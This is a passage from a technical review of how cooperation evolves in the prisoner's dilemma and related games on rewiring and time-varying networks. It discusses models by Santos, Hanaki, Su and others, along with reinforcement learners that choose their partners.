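With b = 3 and c = 1, mixed ties must break more than 1.5 times as often as ties between cooperators. Active linking gives the same limit for φ_CC/φ_CD, so the advantage does not depend on the number of ties growing. Wu and colleagues also found that fewer cooperators are needed at the start if ties between defectors break easily. In their version of the game, defectors earn something from each other, so losing these ties lowers defectors' payoffs.

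### Who cuts a tie, and where the new one goes

Active linking takes the lifetimes of ties as given. In Santos and colleagues' model, they result from the agents' decisions. An agent is satisfied with a tie if the agent at the other end cooperates and dissatisfied if it defects. This applies to defectors too, since everyone earns more from a cooperating partner. When a tie between A and B comes up for review, there are three possibilities:

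| Ends of the tie | Who is dissatisfied | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Nobody | The tie stays |
| A cooperates, B defects | A | With probability p, A moves the tie to a random neighbour of B; otherwise it stays |
| Two defectors | Both | With probability p, A moves the tie to a random neighbour of B; otherwise B moves it to a random neighbour of A |

The probability p comes from the Fermi rule, so the agent with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. Agents also use this rule to decide whether to copy one another's strategies. Each step is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a tie update otherwise.

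When an agent moves a tie, it replaces one partner with another, and the partner it leaves loses a tie. Agents never want to leave a cooperator, so an agent can gain ties while it cooperates but can lose them only while it defects.

Santos and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the new partner from the defector's neighbours. People tend to meet friends of friends, and the defector has also been looking for cooperators, so its neighbours are promising partners. The agent does not check whether the new partner cooperates.

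The main simulations used 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, with an average of 30 ties each. The hardest game had b/c = 2, or T = 2 and S = −1 in normalised payoffs. On a fixed network with this many neighbours, cooperation would require b/c above 30 under Ohtsuki's rule. With rewiring, cooperators took over the whole population once W was above a critical value of about 4.

At the start, a cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours earns 15 − 15 = 0, while a defector with the same mix of neighbours earns 30. Selection is fairly weak (β = 0.005), so the cooperator still has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding when it tries to leave the defector. When considering whether to copy the other, the cooperator does so with probability 54 per cent and the defector with probability 46 per cent. Copying therefore favours defection only slightly, which leaves time for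 ties to change. If the cooperator replaces five defecting neighbours with cooperators, its payoff rises to 20 − 10 = 10. A defector that has lost ten of its 15 cooperating neighbours also earns 10. If these changes go any further, copying favours cooperation.

Stronger selection raises the critical speed because cooperators disappear sooner and find it harder to leave richer defectors. Having more neighbours also raises it, because each tie then comes up for review less often unless W is higher. For example, a network of 1,000 agents with 30 ties each has 15,000 ties, and at W = 4 the average tie comes up for review only about once for every four times an agent revises its strategy.

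### Costly ties and mutual consent

In *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007) made it harder for agents to gain new partners. Maintaining ties reduces an agent's payoff, and each additional tie usually reduces it by more than the last. An agent can drop a partner without the partner's consent, but a new tie forms only if both agents expect to gain from it. When an agent revises its action, it copies the highest earner among itself and its partners, with occasional mistakes. A cooperator gets 1 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector. A defector gets between 1 and 2 from a cooperator and 0.1 from another defector.

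In one setting, an agent with n partners has a total cost of 0.05n², so its nth partner adds 0.05(2n − 1). A cooperator will accept up to ten cooperating partners, since an eleventh would add 1.05 to the cost and return only 1. It drops any defector it reviews, because a tie to a defector returns nothing. If the total cost is instead 0.025n^1.75, a cooperator will accept up to about 65 cooperating partners.

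Cooperation was higher when ties were more costly. Hanaki and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of settings, and on average 27 per cent of agents cooperated. The average was 37 per cent where the cost of ties was high and 19 per cent where it was low. In the settings they used to test population size, cooperation also rose as the population grew from 100 to about 1,000 agents, then levelled off. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that larger populations cooperate more because their networks are sparser.

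Sparse networks help cooperators because a defector with few partners can earn less than a cooperator and so copy it. Suppose a defector earns T = 1.4 from each cooperating partner, and n ties cost 0.05n² in total. A defector with no other partners forms a tie with a cooperator who has three cooperating partners. The cooperator earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and the defector earns 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35, so the defector copies the cooperator. If the defector also had ties to the other three cooperators, it would earn 5.6 − 0.8 = 4.8, and they would copy the defector instead.

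Clustering reduced cooperation in the model, although it helped cooperators on some fixed lattices. Agents who always looked for new partners among their partners' partners cooperated about 11 percentage points less, other things equal, than agents who always approached strangers. On a fixed network, clustering can protect cooperators, who have no way of leaving a defector. Cooperators who can leave need less protection, and clustering makes it easier for a defector to exploit several of them at once. Santos and colleagues' agents also move to a neighbour's neighbour, but they give up the tie to the neighbour in between, so the three don't form a triangle.

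More cooperation does not always mean higher payoffs in this model, because the model also deducts from agents' payoffs for their ties. Across Hanaki and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between the share of cooperators and average payoff was only 0.48.

Cooperation was also higher with faster rewiring, but the estimated effect was small, about 2 percentage points for an increase of 10 in W. The regression behind this estimate fits a straight line to values of W between 0.01 and 100, so it could not have detected a peak at an intermediate speed.

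### Can ties change too fast?

Some models do have such a peak. In one that Fu, Wu and Wang introduced in 2009, each step begins with a randomly chosen tie between a cooperator and a defector. Either the two agents compare payoffs and one copies the other, or the cooperator moves the tie to a random agent anywhere in the population. Defectors cannot move ties. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2017) studied this model in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, using simulations and equations that track how many agents have each combination of cooperating and defecting neighbours.

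The simulations used 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, with an average of ten ties each. Agents almost always copied the higher earner. They played a donation game with an extra payoff of c for every tie, so they gained from having more ties whatever their partners did.

With b/c = 5, cooperators disappeared when W was below about 1.5. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate speed and fell back towards 50 per cent, the initial share of cooperators, as W became very large. When ties change very fast, cooperators leave all their defecting partners before anyone has had time to copy anyone else. The network then splits into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors with no ties between them, so the cooperators are safe but can no longer convert the defectors.

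The peak depends on the payoffs. With b/c = 1.25, defectors converted cooperators more often than the reverse, so any contact between them harmed cooperation. Cooperators survived only if W was above about 9, and faster rewiring then raised their share towards 50 per cent without a peak. When the cost of cooperating was close to zero, slower rewiring was better because cooperators could convert nearly everyone.

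In *Coevolutionary games*, Perc and Szolnoki (2009) contrast this optimum with the critical speed in Santos and colleagues' model, above which cooperators wipe out defectors. They point to who can move a tie and where it goes. The destination matters because the network in that model cannot split. If A leaves B for one of B's neighbours, A and B are still connected through that neighbour, and another rule stops an agent from losing its only tie. While both types exist, at least one tie therefore joins a cooperator to a defector, and either can convert the other through it. Even very fast rewiring cannot cut defectors off for good, so cooperators can benefit from it without losing the chance to convert them.

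Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which defectors leave one another to look for new partners. When ties changed fast, this slightly raised cooperation because defectors kept forming ties to cooperators, who gained partners and could convert the defectors. When ties changed slowly, defectors took over before cooperators could benefit.

Cooperation can also peak at an intermediate rate of forming ties when nobody cuts them. In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008), an agent that passes on its strategy may gain an extra neighbour, whether it cooperates or defects. Successful agents of both types become hubs, but defecting hubs gradually weaken as their neighbours copy them. When agents gained ties too fast for this process to keep up, cooperation fell moderately from its peak.

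### Thresholds that depend on the length of the run

A simulation can also show a threshold because it stops too soon. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, compared several imitation rules with the same rule for changing ties. At each step, the computer picks a random pair of agents, and one of them reviews the other. It forms a tie if the other cooperates and breaks any existing tie if the other defects. There were 20 agents, 15 of whom cooperated at the start, and b/c was 2. Each run lasted 950 steps, enough for each of the 190 pairs to come up five times on average. The outcomes varied widely:

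| How agents imitate | Starting network | Cooperation as W rises |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour if it earned more | Most networks | Almost none below W = 10, then rising |
| Copy a random neighbour if it earned more | Cooperators all tied to one another, defectors isolated | High, then low, then high again |
| Defect if more than 20% of neighbours defect | Most networks | Low at first, then higher |
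| Defect only if most neighbours defect | Most networks | High throughout |
| Fermi rule with β = 1 | Most networks | High throughout |

The pattern in the first row may result from too few strategy updates rather than the threshold in Santos and colleagues' model, which it resembles. At W = 10, a run of 950 steps contains 95 chances to copy, or about five per agent. At W = 100, there are only nine or ten chances among all 20 agents, so most agents never revise their actions and many of the original cooperators are still cooperating when the simulation stops.

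The active-linking calculation can be used to predict the outcome of a longer run. Under Bara and colleagues' rule, two cooperators end up with a permanent tie and two defectors with none. A mixed pair has a tie half the time, because the cooperator breaks it and the defector forms it again. With the values they used, b = 100 and c = 50, an agent earns 50 on average from each cooperator whether it cooperates or defects. A cooperator also loses an average of 25 to each defector. With 15 cooperators and five defectors, a cooperator earns 700 − 125 = 575 and a defector earns 750. Defectors earn more at every mix of the two types, so agents who copy higher earners should end up defecting even if ties change very fast. With b = 150, fast ties would instead create a tipping point at 50 per cent cooperators, and the speed of tie changes could affect the long-run outcome.

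In the second row, cooperation is lowest when ties change at an intermediate speed. When ties change slowly, a defector that joins the group of cooperators has only one partner and earns 100. The cooperators earn about 700 each, so the defector soon copies them. When ties change faster, the defector may collect eight partners before it compares payoffs. It then earns 800, and cooperators start to copy it. When ties change faster still, the run ends before many agents have copied anyone.

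Bara and colleagues attribute the high cooperation in the last row to pressure from the many cooperators at the start. But payoffs in this game are multiples of 50, so with β = 1 the Fermi rule hardly differs from copying a neighbour who earned more. It is unclear why the two rules lead to such different results.

Bara and colleagues conclude that most thresholds in speed would disappear if the simulations ran forever, and the outcome would then depend on the game, the starting network and how agents imitate. This is a good reason to distrust thresholds found in short runs, including experiments of a few dozen rounds. But short runs don't explain the critical speed in Santos and colleagues' model. They counted how many simulations ended in full cooperation and let them run for up to 100 million generations, so their cooperators had time to change.

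Short runs can also understate cooperation. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, a 2025 study of reward learners, cooperation at one intermediate rewiring setting fell at first and recovered only after about 10,000 rounds.

### Knowing who defected and finding someone new

These models make it easy to punish defectors. Active linking assumes that ties between cooperators and defectors break sooner, but does not specify how agents recognise a defector. Perc and Szolnoki warn that a rule can favour cooperators too directly, for example by having them seek each other out. They argue that defectors should be just as good at choosing partners. Santos and colleagues' rule largely meets this standard, since cooperators and defectors decide about ties in the same way, but the model of Fu, Wu and Wang does not, because only cooperators can leave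 a partner.

Cooperators can also benefit when only defectors cut ties. Perc and Szolnoki describe a 2004 model by Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel in which agents copy their most successful neighbour and only ties between two defectors can be broken. One of the two then looks for a new partner. In a game with S = 0, a probability of just 0.01 that such a tie would be broken was enough for almost complete cooperation, and it made little difference whether these ties changed slowly or fast.

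Cooperation can also survive when agents are often wrong about their partners. Suppose that each time a tie comes up for review, one of the two agents is picked at random and breaks the tie if it believes the other defected. Beliefs are wrong with probability e. A tie between two cooperators then breaks with probability e. A tie between a cooperator and a defector breaks with probability one half, because the two are equally likely to be picked, and the cooperator breaks it with probability 1 − e and the defector with probability e. If broken ties are replaced as in Wu and colleagues' model, full cooperation resists defectors when 1/(2e) > T. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds if agents are wrong less than a third of the time. With b/c = 1.25, T is 5 and the limit is a tenth.

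Agents mainly need to know how their current partners behave, which they can often tell from their own payoffs. Information about strangers can lower cooperation. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, telling agents what a potential partner had last done lowered it by about 9 percentage points, because cooperators turned away defectors whom they might have converted. Agents also cooperated more if they based their trust in strangers only on past encounters with strangers. As in Lucier and colleagues' model, defectors are especially common among agents looking for partners, so an agent who judges strangers by its existing partners will be too trusting.

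Guaranteed replacement of ties gives cooperators a further advantage. In Santos and colleagues' model, a cooperator loses nothing by leaving a defector, because it immediately gets another partner, who cannot refuse. Hanaki and colleagues removed this guarantee, and their results were much less favourable to cooperators. Even with costly ties, which helped cooperation, fewer than 25 per cent of agents cooperated in nearly half of the simulations, and more than 75 per cent did so in only one in seven. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowered cooperation by about 83 percentage points, whereas Santos and colleagues obtained full cooperation at T = 2. The models also differ in how agents imitate, so replacement may not account for the whole difference.

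The advantage cooperators gain from rewiring, like the advantage of cooperating hubs on fixed networks, depends on agents comparing total payoffs. Where almost everyone cooperates, a defector earns more per tie than a cooperator, so imitators who compared average payoffs per tie would copy the defector no matter how many partners it had lost.

Defectors can also benefit from replacing ties. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, agents differ in how readily they change partners, and this trait evolves along with cooperation. Defectors evolved to change partners more readily than cooperators, who tended to form lasting ties once the risk of exploitation was gone. The defectors' constant search for new partners made the network more unequal, which helped cooperators survive but also stopped them from eliminating defectors.

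## What if ties change for reasons unrelated to behaviour?

When rewiring is exogenous, meaning unrelated to behaviour, cooperators and defectors gain and lose ties equally often, so defectors don't end up with fewer partners. This is why experimenters use shuffled ties as a control. One would expect such rewiring only to harm cooperation, by breaking up the clusters that copying creates.

Early simulations with real contact data supported this expectation. Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, used records of who was near whom among 100 people at a university over about six months and 78 people at a conference over four days. Simulated agents played with whoever was nearby, added up their payoffs for a while, and then imitated by the Fermi rule. Cooperation was lowest when agents revised their strategies often. In the university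 data, it rose as the time between revisions grew to about two months, at which point the results matched those for a fixed network of all the contacts. Cardillo and colleagues concluded that changing ties favour selfish behaviour.

### Networks that take turns

Su, McAvoy and Plotkin's 2023 model shows that the expectation can be wrong. It has a set of networks that all connect the same N agents. In each step, everyone plays the donation game with their current neighbours, and one random agent updates by the death-birth rule. The population then moves from the current network β to network γ with probability q_βγ. These transition probabilities do not depend on what anyone does. For example, if a population of 100 switches between two networks with probability 0.01 per step, each network lasts 100 updates on average. This is one generation, in which each agent updates once on average.

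Su and colleagues derive a condition for when weak selection favours cooperation, using two quantities for each network. One is an agent's reproductive value, the chance that its action would eventually take over if payoffs had no influence. On a fixed network, this is proportional to the agent's degree. When networks change, the reproductive value π_i^β of agent i on network β satisfies

π_i^β = Σ_γ q_βγ [(1 − 1/N)π_i^γ + (1/N) Σ_j p_ji^β π_j^γ]

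where p_ji^β is the chance that j copies i when j updates on network β. The first term in the brackets covers the case in which i keeps its action, and the second adds the agents who copy it. Both use the reproductive values on the next network, because an action copied today has to survive there.

The other quantity is the coalescence time, which measures how far back in time two agents' actions share a source. Its equations average over the networks that may have come before the current one. Both sets of equations are linear, as they are on a fixed network.

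The condition then compares cooperators with their rivals for each place that an updating agent leaves open. It weights each comparison by how often the network is in use and by the reproductive value of the place after the next transition. The transitions therefore affect the weights and the coalescence times, but not how much an agent earns from a given set of neighbours.

### A star and a complete network

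In Su and colleagues' main example, the population consists of two communities of equal size. One is a star and the other is complete, meaning all its members have ties to one another. A single tie joins the star's hub to one agent in the complete community, who becomes the new star's hub when the communities swap structures.

If the communities never swap, cooperation does badly because the complete community has almost all the reproductive value (96 per cent with 100 agents). Cooperation would have to succeed there, but the formula for fixed networks gives a complete community of N/2 agents a critical ratio of 1 − N/2, or −49 in this case. A negative ratio means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection would instead favour agents who lower their own payoff to harm their neighbours.

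But if the communities swap about once a generation, selection favours cooperation when b/c is above about 7, even in large populations. This would not happen on either network if it were fixed.

The star helps by making its members' actions alike. The hub has one tie to the other community, but the outer agents can copy only the hub, so most of them have the same action within a few generations. Different actions can coexist for much longer in a complete community. In one with 500 members, two members' actions trace back to a common source an average of about 250 generations earlier. When the communities swap structures once a generation, that average is about eight generations, whatever the communities' size.

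Each community therefore tends to consist mostly of cooperators or mostly of defectors. In a complete community of cooperators, everyone earns b − c from each of many ties, while agents in a complete community of defectors earn almost nothing. When the hub of the neighbouring star updates, it can copy one of its outer agents or the agent at the other end of the tie between the communities. The hub is more likely to copy that agent if it earns a lot in a community of cooperators. If the hub copies it, the outer agents soon copy the hub.

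In a large population, the condition comes down to

(4/3)(b − c) > 8c

The left side represents competition between communities, in which cooperators gain b − c per tie. This competition is rare in large populations, but two large communities can also differ for a long time, and these two effects of size cancel out. The right side represents competition within the complete community, where everyone gets nearly the same help but defectors avoid the cost c. They keep this advantage for as long as the two types coexist. Rearranging the inequality gives b/c > 7.

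The same calculation for other switching speeds gives:

| Average time before a swap (generations) | Time back to a common source within the complete community (generations) | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 106 | 106 |

Slow switching hurts cooperation because defectors can exploit cooperators for longer before the community becomes a star again. These figures assume that the population is much larger than the number of generations between swaps. If swaps are so rare that one action usually takes over before the next swap, the result is the same as on a fixed network.

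### Uneven across space or across time

Su and colleagues also found that uneven activity across space tends to inhibit cooperation, while uneven activity across time tends to promote it. For example, if the two communities never swap, ties are always dense in one and sparse in the other. Agents with many ties have most of the reproductive value, so the outcome depends mainly on the dense community, where cooperators do worst.

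Now suppose that both communities are stars at the same time and complete at the same time, so that activity is uneven only across time. If they switch once a generation, the critical ratio in a large population is again 7. The result depends on each community being sparse some of the time, not on the two being sparse at different times. A community's members become alike while it is a star, and they are still mostly alike when it becomes complete and payoffs are high.

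These results depend on weak selection, which is hard to satisfy here because agents add up payoffs over many ties. With 100 agents, b = 8 and c = 1, a member of a complete community of 50 cooperators earns 49 × 7 = 343. Even at δ = 0.01, a neighbour choosing whom to copy would give this member a weight of 4.43, compared with 1 for an agent who earns nothing. Selection would be weak only if δ were well below 0.003.

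The results also depend on imitation, since myopic best responders would defect whichever network was in use.

### Simulations with recorded contacts

A star that turns into a complete network is an extreme case. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, 2020) tested more realistic changes using records of face-to-face contacts. A temporal network is a sequence of snapshots, each showing the ties active during some period. An earlier version with the same title (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) lists the four groups whose contacts were recorded: 113 people at a conference, 180 and 327 students at a French high school in different years, and 92 people in an office building.

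Li and colleagues combined the contacts in successive windows of 1 to 24 hours into snapshots. Agents played g rounds on each snapshot before moving to the next, and could imitate after each round. The game had T above 1 and S = 0, and agents used a version of the replicator rule. Half of them cooperated at the start. Li and colleagues did not assume weak selection, and they measured the average share of cooperators after a million rounds, whereas Su and colleagues used the fixation probability.

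Cooperation was generally higher on the changing networks than on a fixed network of all the recorded contacts, except when g was small, because the ties then changed before clusters could form. Li and colleagues argue that this exception explains Cardillo and colleagues' result, because agents in the earlier study played only once on each snapshot and revised their strategies comparatively rarely.

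Li and colleagues conclude that change alone is enough to improve cooperation. But the fixed network in the comparison has many more ties than any snapshot. Someone who meets five new people a day has five ties in each daily snapshot and 35 in a network of the whole week. Having fewer ties often helps cooperators even on fixed networks, so part of the benefit may come from sparse ties rather than change. Consistent with this, the benefit shrank in simulations on artificial networks when each snapshot contained a larger fraction of the ties.

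Human contact is also bursty, with short periods of intense activity between long quiet ones. When Li and colleagues shuffled the times and partners of the contacts, the bursts disappeared and cooperation rose in all four groups. They attribute this to bursts making people active at different times, which makes it harder for cooperators to keep a stable cluster together. This is compatible with Su and colleagues' result about time, because everyone in a community becomes more or less active together in the example with two communities, whereas in real data one person's burst can fall in another's quiet period.

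To compare these effects, Li and colleagues measured temporality, the share of ties that change from one snapshot to the next. If two successive snapshots have ten ties each and share six, there are 14 different ties. Eight of them appear in only one snapshot, so the temporality is 8/14, or 0.57. Cooperation was highest at intermediate temporality. Clusters break up when temporality is very high, and the network is almost fixed when it is very low.

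They support this with a calculation that treats defection like an infection. If a is the average activity in a snapshot, the threshold that defection must pass to spread is

2/(1 + √(1 + Var(a)/E(a)²))

where E(a) is the mean and Var(a) the variance across snapshots. The threshold is 1 if activity is always the same, and 0.88 if it alternates between 0.1 and 0.9. In all four groups, it was highest for windows of intermediate length. However, the calculation uses fixed average chances of switching between cooperation and defection, so it leaves out how payoffs depend on an agent's neighbours. It cannot show by itself why clusters of cooperators succeed.

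### When switching slowly is better

In Su and colleagues' example, frequent swaps help cooperation, but Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, found that slower switching was better for cooperation on more ordinary networks. Their starting networks had 200 agents with an average of six ties each, and each snapshot contained a random fraction of those ties. Updating agents could copy a neighbour or keep their own action, and selection was weak.

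The longer each snapshot lasted, the lower the critical ratio was. This is compatible with Su and colleagues' findings. A complete community favours defectors however large the benefit is, so cooperation does better if the community soon becomes a star. On a sparse random snapshot, cooperation can succeed if the benefit is large enough, and a longer-lasting snapshot gives cooperators time to form clusters.

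Changing ties also reversed a result about hubs. On fixed networks under weak selection, cooperation needs a higher b/c on a scale-free network than on a random network in which everyone has the same degree. When each snapshot contained 30 per cent of the ties, the scale-free network was better for cooperation, because hubs spread actions quickly enough for clusters to form before the ties changed. With 70 per cent of the ties, the network with equal degrees was better again, because the hubs' speed no longer made up for their other effects. In the contact data, uneven networks likewise did better than even ones when snapshots covered short periods and worse when they covered long ones.

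Alternating between scale-free and equal-degree networks gave the lowest chance of full cooperation. The researchers attribute this to the lack of similarity between successive snapshots. By that reasoning, alternating between a star and a complete network should also be harmful, since they are also very different. The likely reason it isn't in Su and colleagues' example is that each community keeps the same members, so a group of cooperators stays together even though the ties within it change.

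Switching also has no general tendency to help the better type. *Fixation probability in evolutionary dynamics on switching temporal networks* (2023) examines a simpler case under birth-death updating, in which a mutant has the same advantage whatever its neighbours. In most cases, switching between two networks amplified this advantage less than either network did when fixed. In Su and colleagues' example, the result of switching was also not an average of the two fixed results, but it favoured cooperation. Their theory covers any set of networks, but the example proves only that switching can help cooperation, not that it usually does.

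### Changing only whom agents observe

In the models so far, agents copy the same neighbours they play with, so a change of ties affects both payoffs and learning. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, separate the two. Their agents always play with the same neighbours but can observe and copy only some of them in each snapshot, and this subset changes from one snapshot to the next. Agents use death-birth updating under weak selection, and payoffs are averages over neighbours.

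The critical ratio was lower than when agents could always observe all their neighbours, both in artificial networks and in contact data from an office, a high school and a village. The ratio fell as snapshots contained fewer ties or lasted longer, but even switching snapshots every ten rounds did not harm cooperation. When the ties for playing also changed, frequent switching could raise the critical ratio or make it impossible for cooperation to be favoured.

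On a lattice where each agent played with eight neighbours, sparse observation lowered the critical ratio, and so helped cooperation, only when some agents could observe more neighbours than others. The ratio was 20.44 whether everyone could observe eight, six or four neighbours. Zhao and colleagues measure inequality in observation by ξ, the average squared number of observed neighbours divided by the square of the average number. If everyone observes the same number, ξ is 1.

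Their approximation becomes simple for a large population in which everyone plays with k neighbours and there is no correlation between how many neighbours an agent can observe and how many its observed neighbours can:

(b/c)* ≈ 2k/(1 + ξ)

If everyone observes equally many neighbours, the critical ratio is the familiar threshold k. Now suppose that k = 6, and that half of the agents observe one neighbour while the other half observe five. The average number observed is 3 and the average square is 13, so ξ is 13/9 and the critical ratio falls from 6 to about 4.9.

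The approximation depends on how likely an agent is to copy a neighbour that has just helped it. A cooperator gains when someone it helps becomes a cooperator and helps in return. An agent that can observe only one neighbour always copies that neighbour when it updates, while an agent with many observers can spread its action widely. Ties between these two kinds of agent make it more likely that help is returned.

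A fixed network with very unequal observation may split into separate parts, and cooperation cannot spread between them. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, cooperation reached only part of the population on such a network. When the snapshots changed, new ties joined the parts, and cooperation eventually reached everyone.

### When the order matters

*Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (Meng, McAvoy and Li, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which agents can copy a fixed set of neighbours but play with different ones over time. Changing only the order of the snapshots raised or lowered the critical ratio. Early snapshots matter most, because the chance that cooperators and defectors still coexist falls rapidly with time.

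Cooperation did best when agents with few ties played early and hubs played late. Playing with hubs is less useful to cooperators because a hub has many neighbours to copy and so is less likely to copy the one who helped it. Meng and colleagues tested the effect of playing order on a network built by adding agents one at a time, with each new agent more likely to form ties to agents who already had many. Early arrivals became hubs, so playing in order of arrival was the worst for cooperation and gave the highest critical ratio. Reversing the order lowered the ratio markedly.

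Growth can nevertheless help cooperation if the population starts small. According to *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, cooperators can take over a small population and then spread in stages as it grows, with each established cluster resisting new defectors. In Meng and colleagues' model, everyone is present from the start and can copy or be copied before they have played, so cooperators have no small population to take over first. Even in growing populations, the outcome depends on how newcomers join, and different patterns of growth from two agents with one tie can lead to completely different results.

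## How do reward learners who choose their partners come to cooperate?

Among imitators, rewiring helps cooperators because defectors lose partners, earn less and are copied less often. Reward learners don't copy others, so they learn nothing from another defector's losses. Each agent has to find out for itself that cooperating brings it more or better partners.

### Visits that pay

Skyrms and Pemantle (2000), in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, began with agents who learn only whom to visit. Agent i keeps a weight w_ij for every other agent j and visits j with probability

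w_ij / Σ_k w_ik

All weights start at 1. After each visit, agent i adds its payoff to the weight of the agent it visited.

Reward learners can come to prefer some partners even when all are equally good, so a strong tie between two of them does not prove that they suit each other. Suppose there are ten agents and every visit gives the visitor a reward of 1. An agent's first visit raises its chance of choosing that host again from 1/9 to 2/10, and a second visit to the same host raises it further. After a few hundred rounds, the chances settle at random values that differ from run to run. In one run, an agent ended up visiting another more than half the time.

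The pattern becomes sharper if agents forget. If visitor and host both gain 1 and old weights shrink by a tenth each round, the agents split into pairs, who visit only each other, and occasionally into stars, in which one agent visits all the others in the star and they visit only it. If agents also make rare random visits, the larger stars break up and mostly pairs remain, with one group of three if the number of agents is odd. Kious and Tarrès (2016), in *Reinforcement learning in social networks*, proved that stable groups are also star-shaped in a related model, where two agents can interact only if each picks the other.

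Skyrms and Pemantle then used the payoffs of a stag hunt. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets 0.75 whatever its partner does, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. If agents met at random, cooperating would have a higher expected payoff than defecting only if more than three quarters of them cooperated.

Suppose at first that nobody changes their action and nobody forgets. A cooperator gains nothing from visiting defectors, so in time it visits only cooperators. Defectors earn the same whomever they visit, but they also end up visiting each other, because a defector gains from being visited and so becomes more likely to return the visit. A cooperator gains nothing from a defector's visit, so it has no reason to return it.

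Once this sorting is complete, cooperators earn 1 and defectors 0.75, even if cooperators are a minority. The outcome depends on whether the agents sort themselves before they change their actions. Skyrms and Pemantle tested this by letting agents switch, with probability q in each round, to whichever action had earned more in the round before. After 1,000 rounds, everyone cooperated in 22 per cent of runs with q = 0.1 and in 71 per cent with q = 0.01. Everyone defected in the rest. When the weights started at 1,000 instead of 1, fewer than 1 per cent of runs ended in cooperation at either value of q, because a single good visit hardly changed where an agent went next.

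In this model, agents use reinforcement learning only to choose their partners. Their rule for switching actions is closer to imitation, since it requires them to know what others earned.

The agents can sort themselves by type long before the network reaches its final shape. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, had each agent choose two companions per round, while old weights shrank by a fraction x. They proved that the population always splits into cliques of three to five in the end, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with 1/x. With six agents and equal payoffs for everyone, they ran 1,000 simulations of up to a million rounds for each x:

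| Share of old weight lost per round (x) | Runs that split into cliques |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

In a three-player stag hunt, by contrast, cooperators had almost stopped choosing defectors after about 25 rounds at x = 0.5, and after 200 rounds even at x = 0.001. But fast forgetting could also keep defectors choosing cooperators who never chose them back. At x = 0.5, at least one defector was still doing this after 10,000 rounds in 384 of 1,000 runs, whereas this never happened at x = 0.1.

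Cooperators and defectors separate easily in a stag hunt because defectors gain nothing from visiting cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns most by visiting a cooperator, so both types learn through reinforcement to visit cooperators. Cooperators then need some way to treat defectors differently or to leave them.

### Choosing partners by their last action

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which agents learn both whom to play with and how to play. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who cannot refuse, and the two play once. An agent may be picked by many others in the same round or by none.

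The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player. The extra 1 means that a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 instead of −1, so being chosen as a partner never reduces an agent's payoff.

Each agent has two small neural networks, which it trains separately by Q-learning. It uses one to choose a partner, based on every other agent's last action, and the other to decide whether to cooperate, based only on the partner's last action. So an agent can learn four ways of playing: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last action (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite of it.

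When the computer paired agents at random, they soon learned to defect and never recovered. When they chose their own partners, they went through four phases, which Anastassacos and colleagues traced over 14 runs:

| Training episodes | What agents learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | To defect, since they cannot yet choose partners well | Mutual defection spreads |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To choose partners who last cooperated, and defect against them | Exploitation spreads |
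| 5,000 to 10,000 | To defect against partners who last defected | Exploitation falls and mutual cooperation rises |
| From about 10,000 | To play tit-for-tat, in most cases | Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome |

By 10,000 episodes, about 90 per cent of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000 episodes, both agents cooperated in a large majority of games.

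At first, partner selection helped defectors find victims. Around episode 2,500, cooperators received far more invitations than anyone else but earned about the same, since most of the agents who invited them defected. Cooperation became worthwhile only when enough agents refused to cooperate with partners who had just defected. Defectors could still choose partners who looked cooperative, but those partners were now likely to be playing tit-for-tat.

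The agents that punished defectors did not earn the most. Others see only an agent's last action, so an agent that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself and gets fewer invitations in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and still benefited when others punished defectors. A longer public record of each agent's actions might reduce the problem.

The result also depends on how often agents try random actions. When they explored more, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When they explored too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

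*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) gave reward learners a separate way to punish. Agents who could punish defectors and choose partners ended up cooperating more than agents who could only punish. Without partner selection, cooperation rose for short periods, then free-riding returned.

### What it is worth to keep a partner

These simulations show that choosing partners can help, but not how large the benefit has to be. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive a condition for a simpler model in which a fixed rule, Out-for-Tat, determines when partners separate. Two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each gets a new partner at random from the population.

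Each agent has a single probability x of cooperating, whoever its partner is. It plays an episode of H rounds and then makes the actions it took more likely, the more so the larger the total reward that followed them. This is a policy-gradient rule, which adjusts the probability of an action directly instead of keeping a table of values. On average, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG

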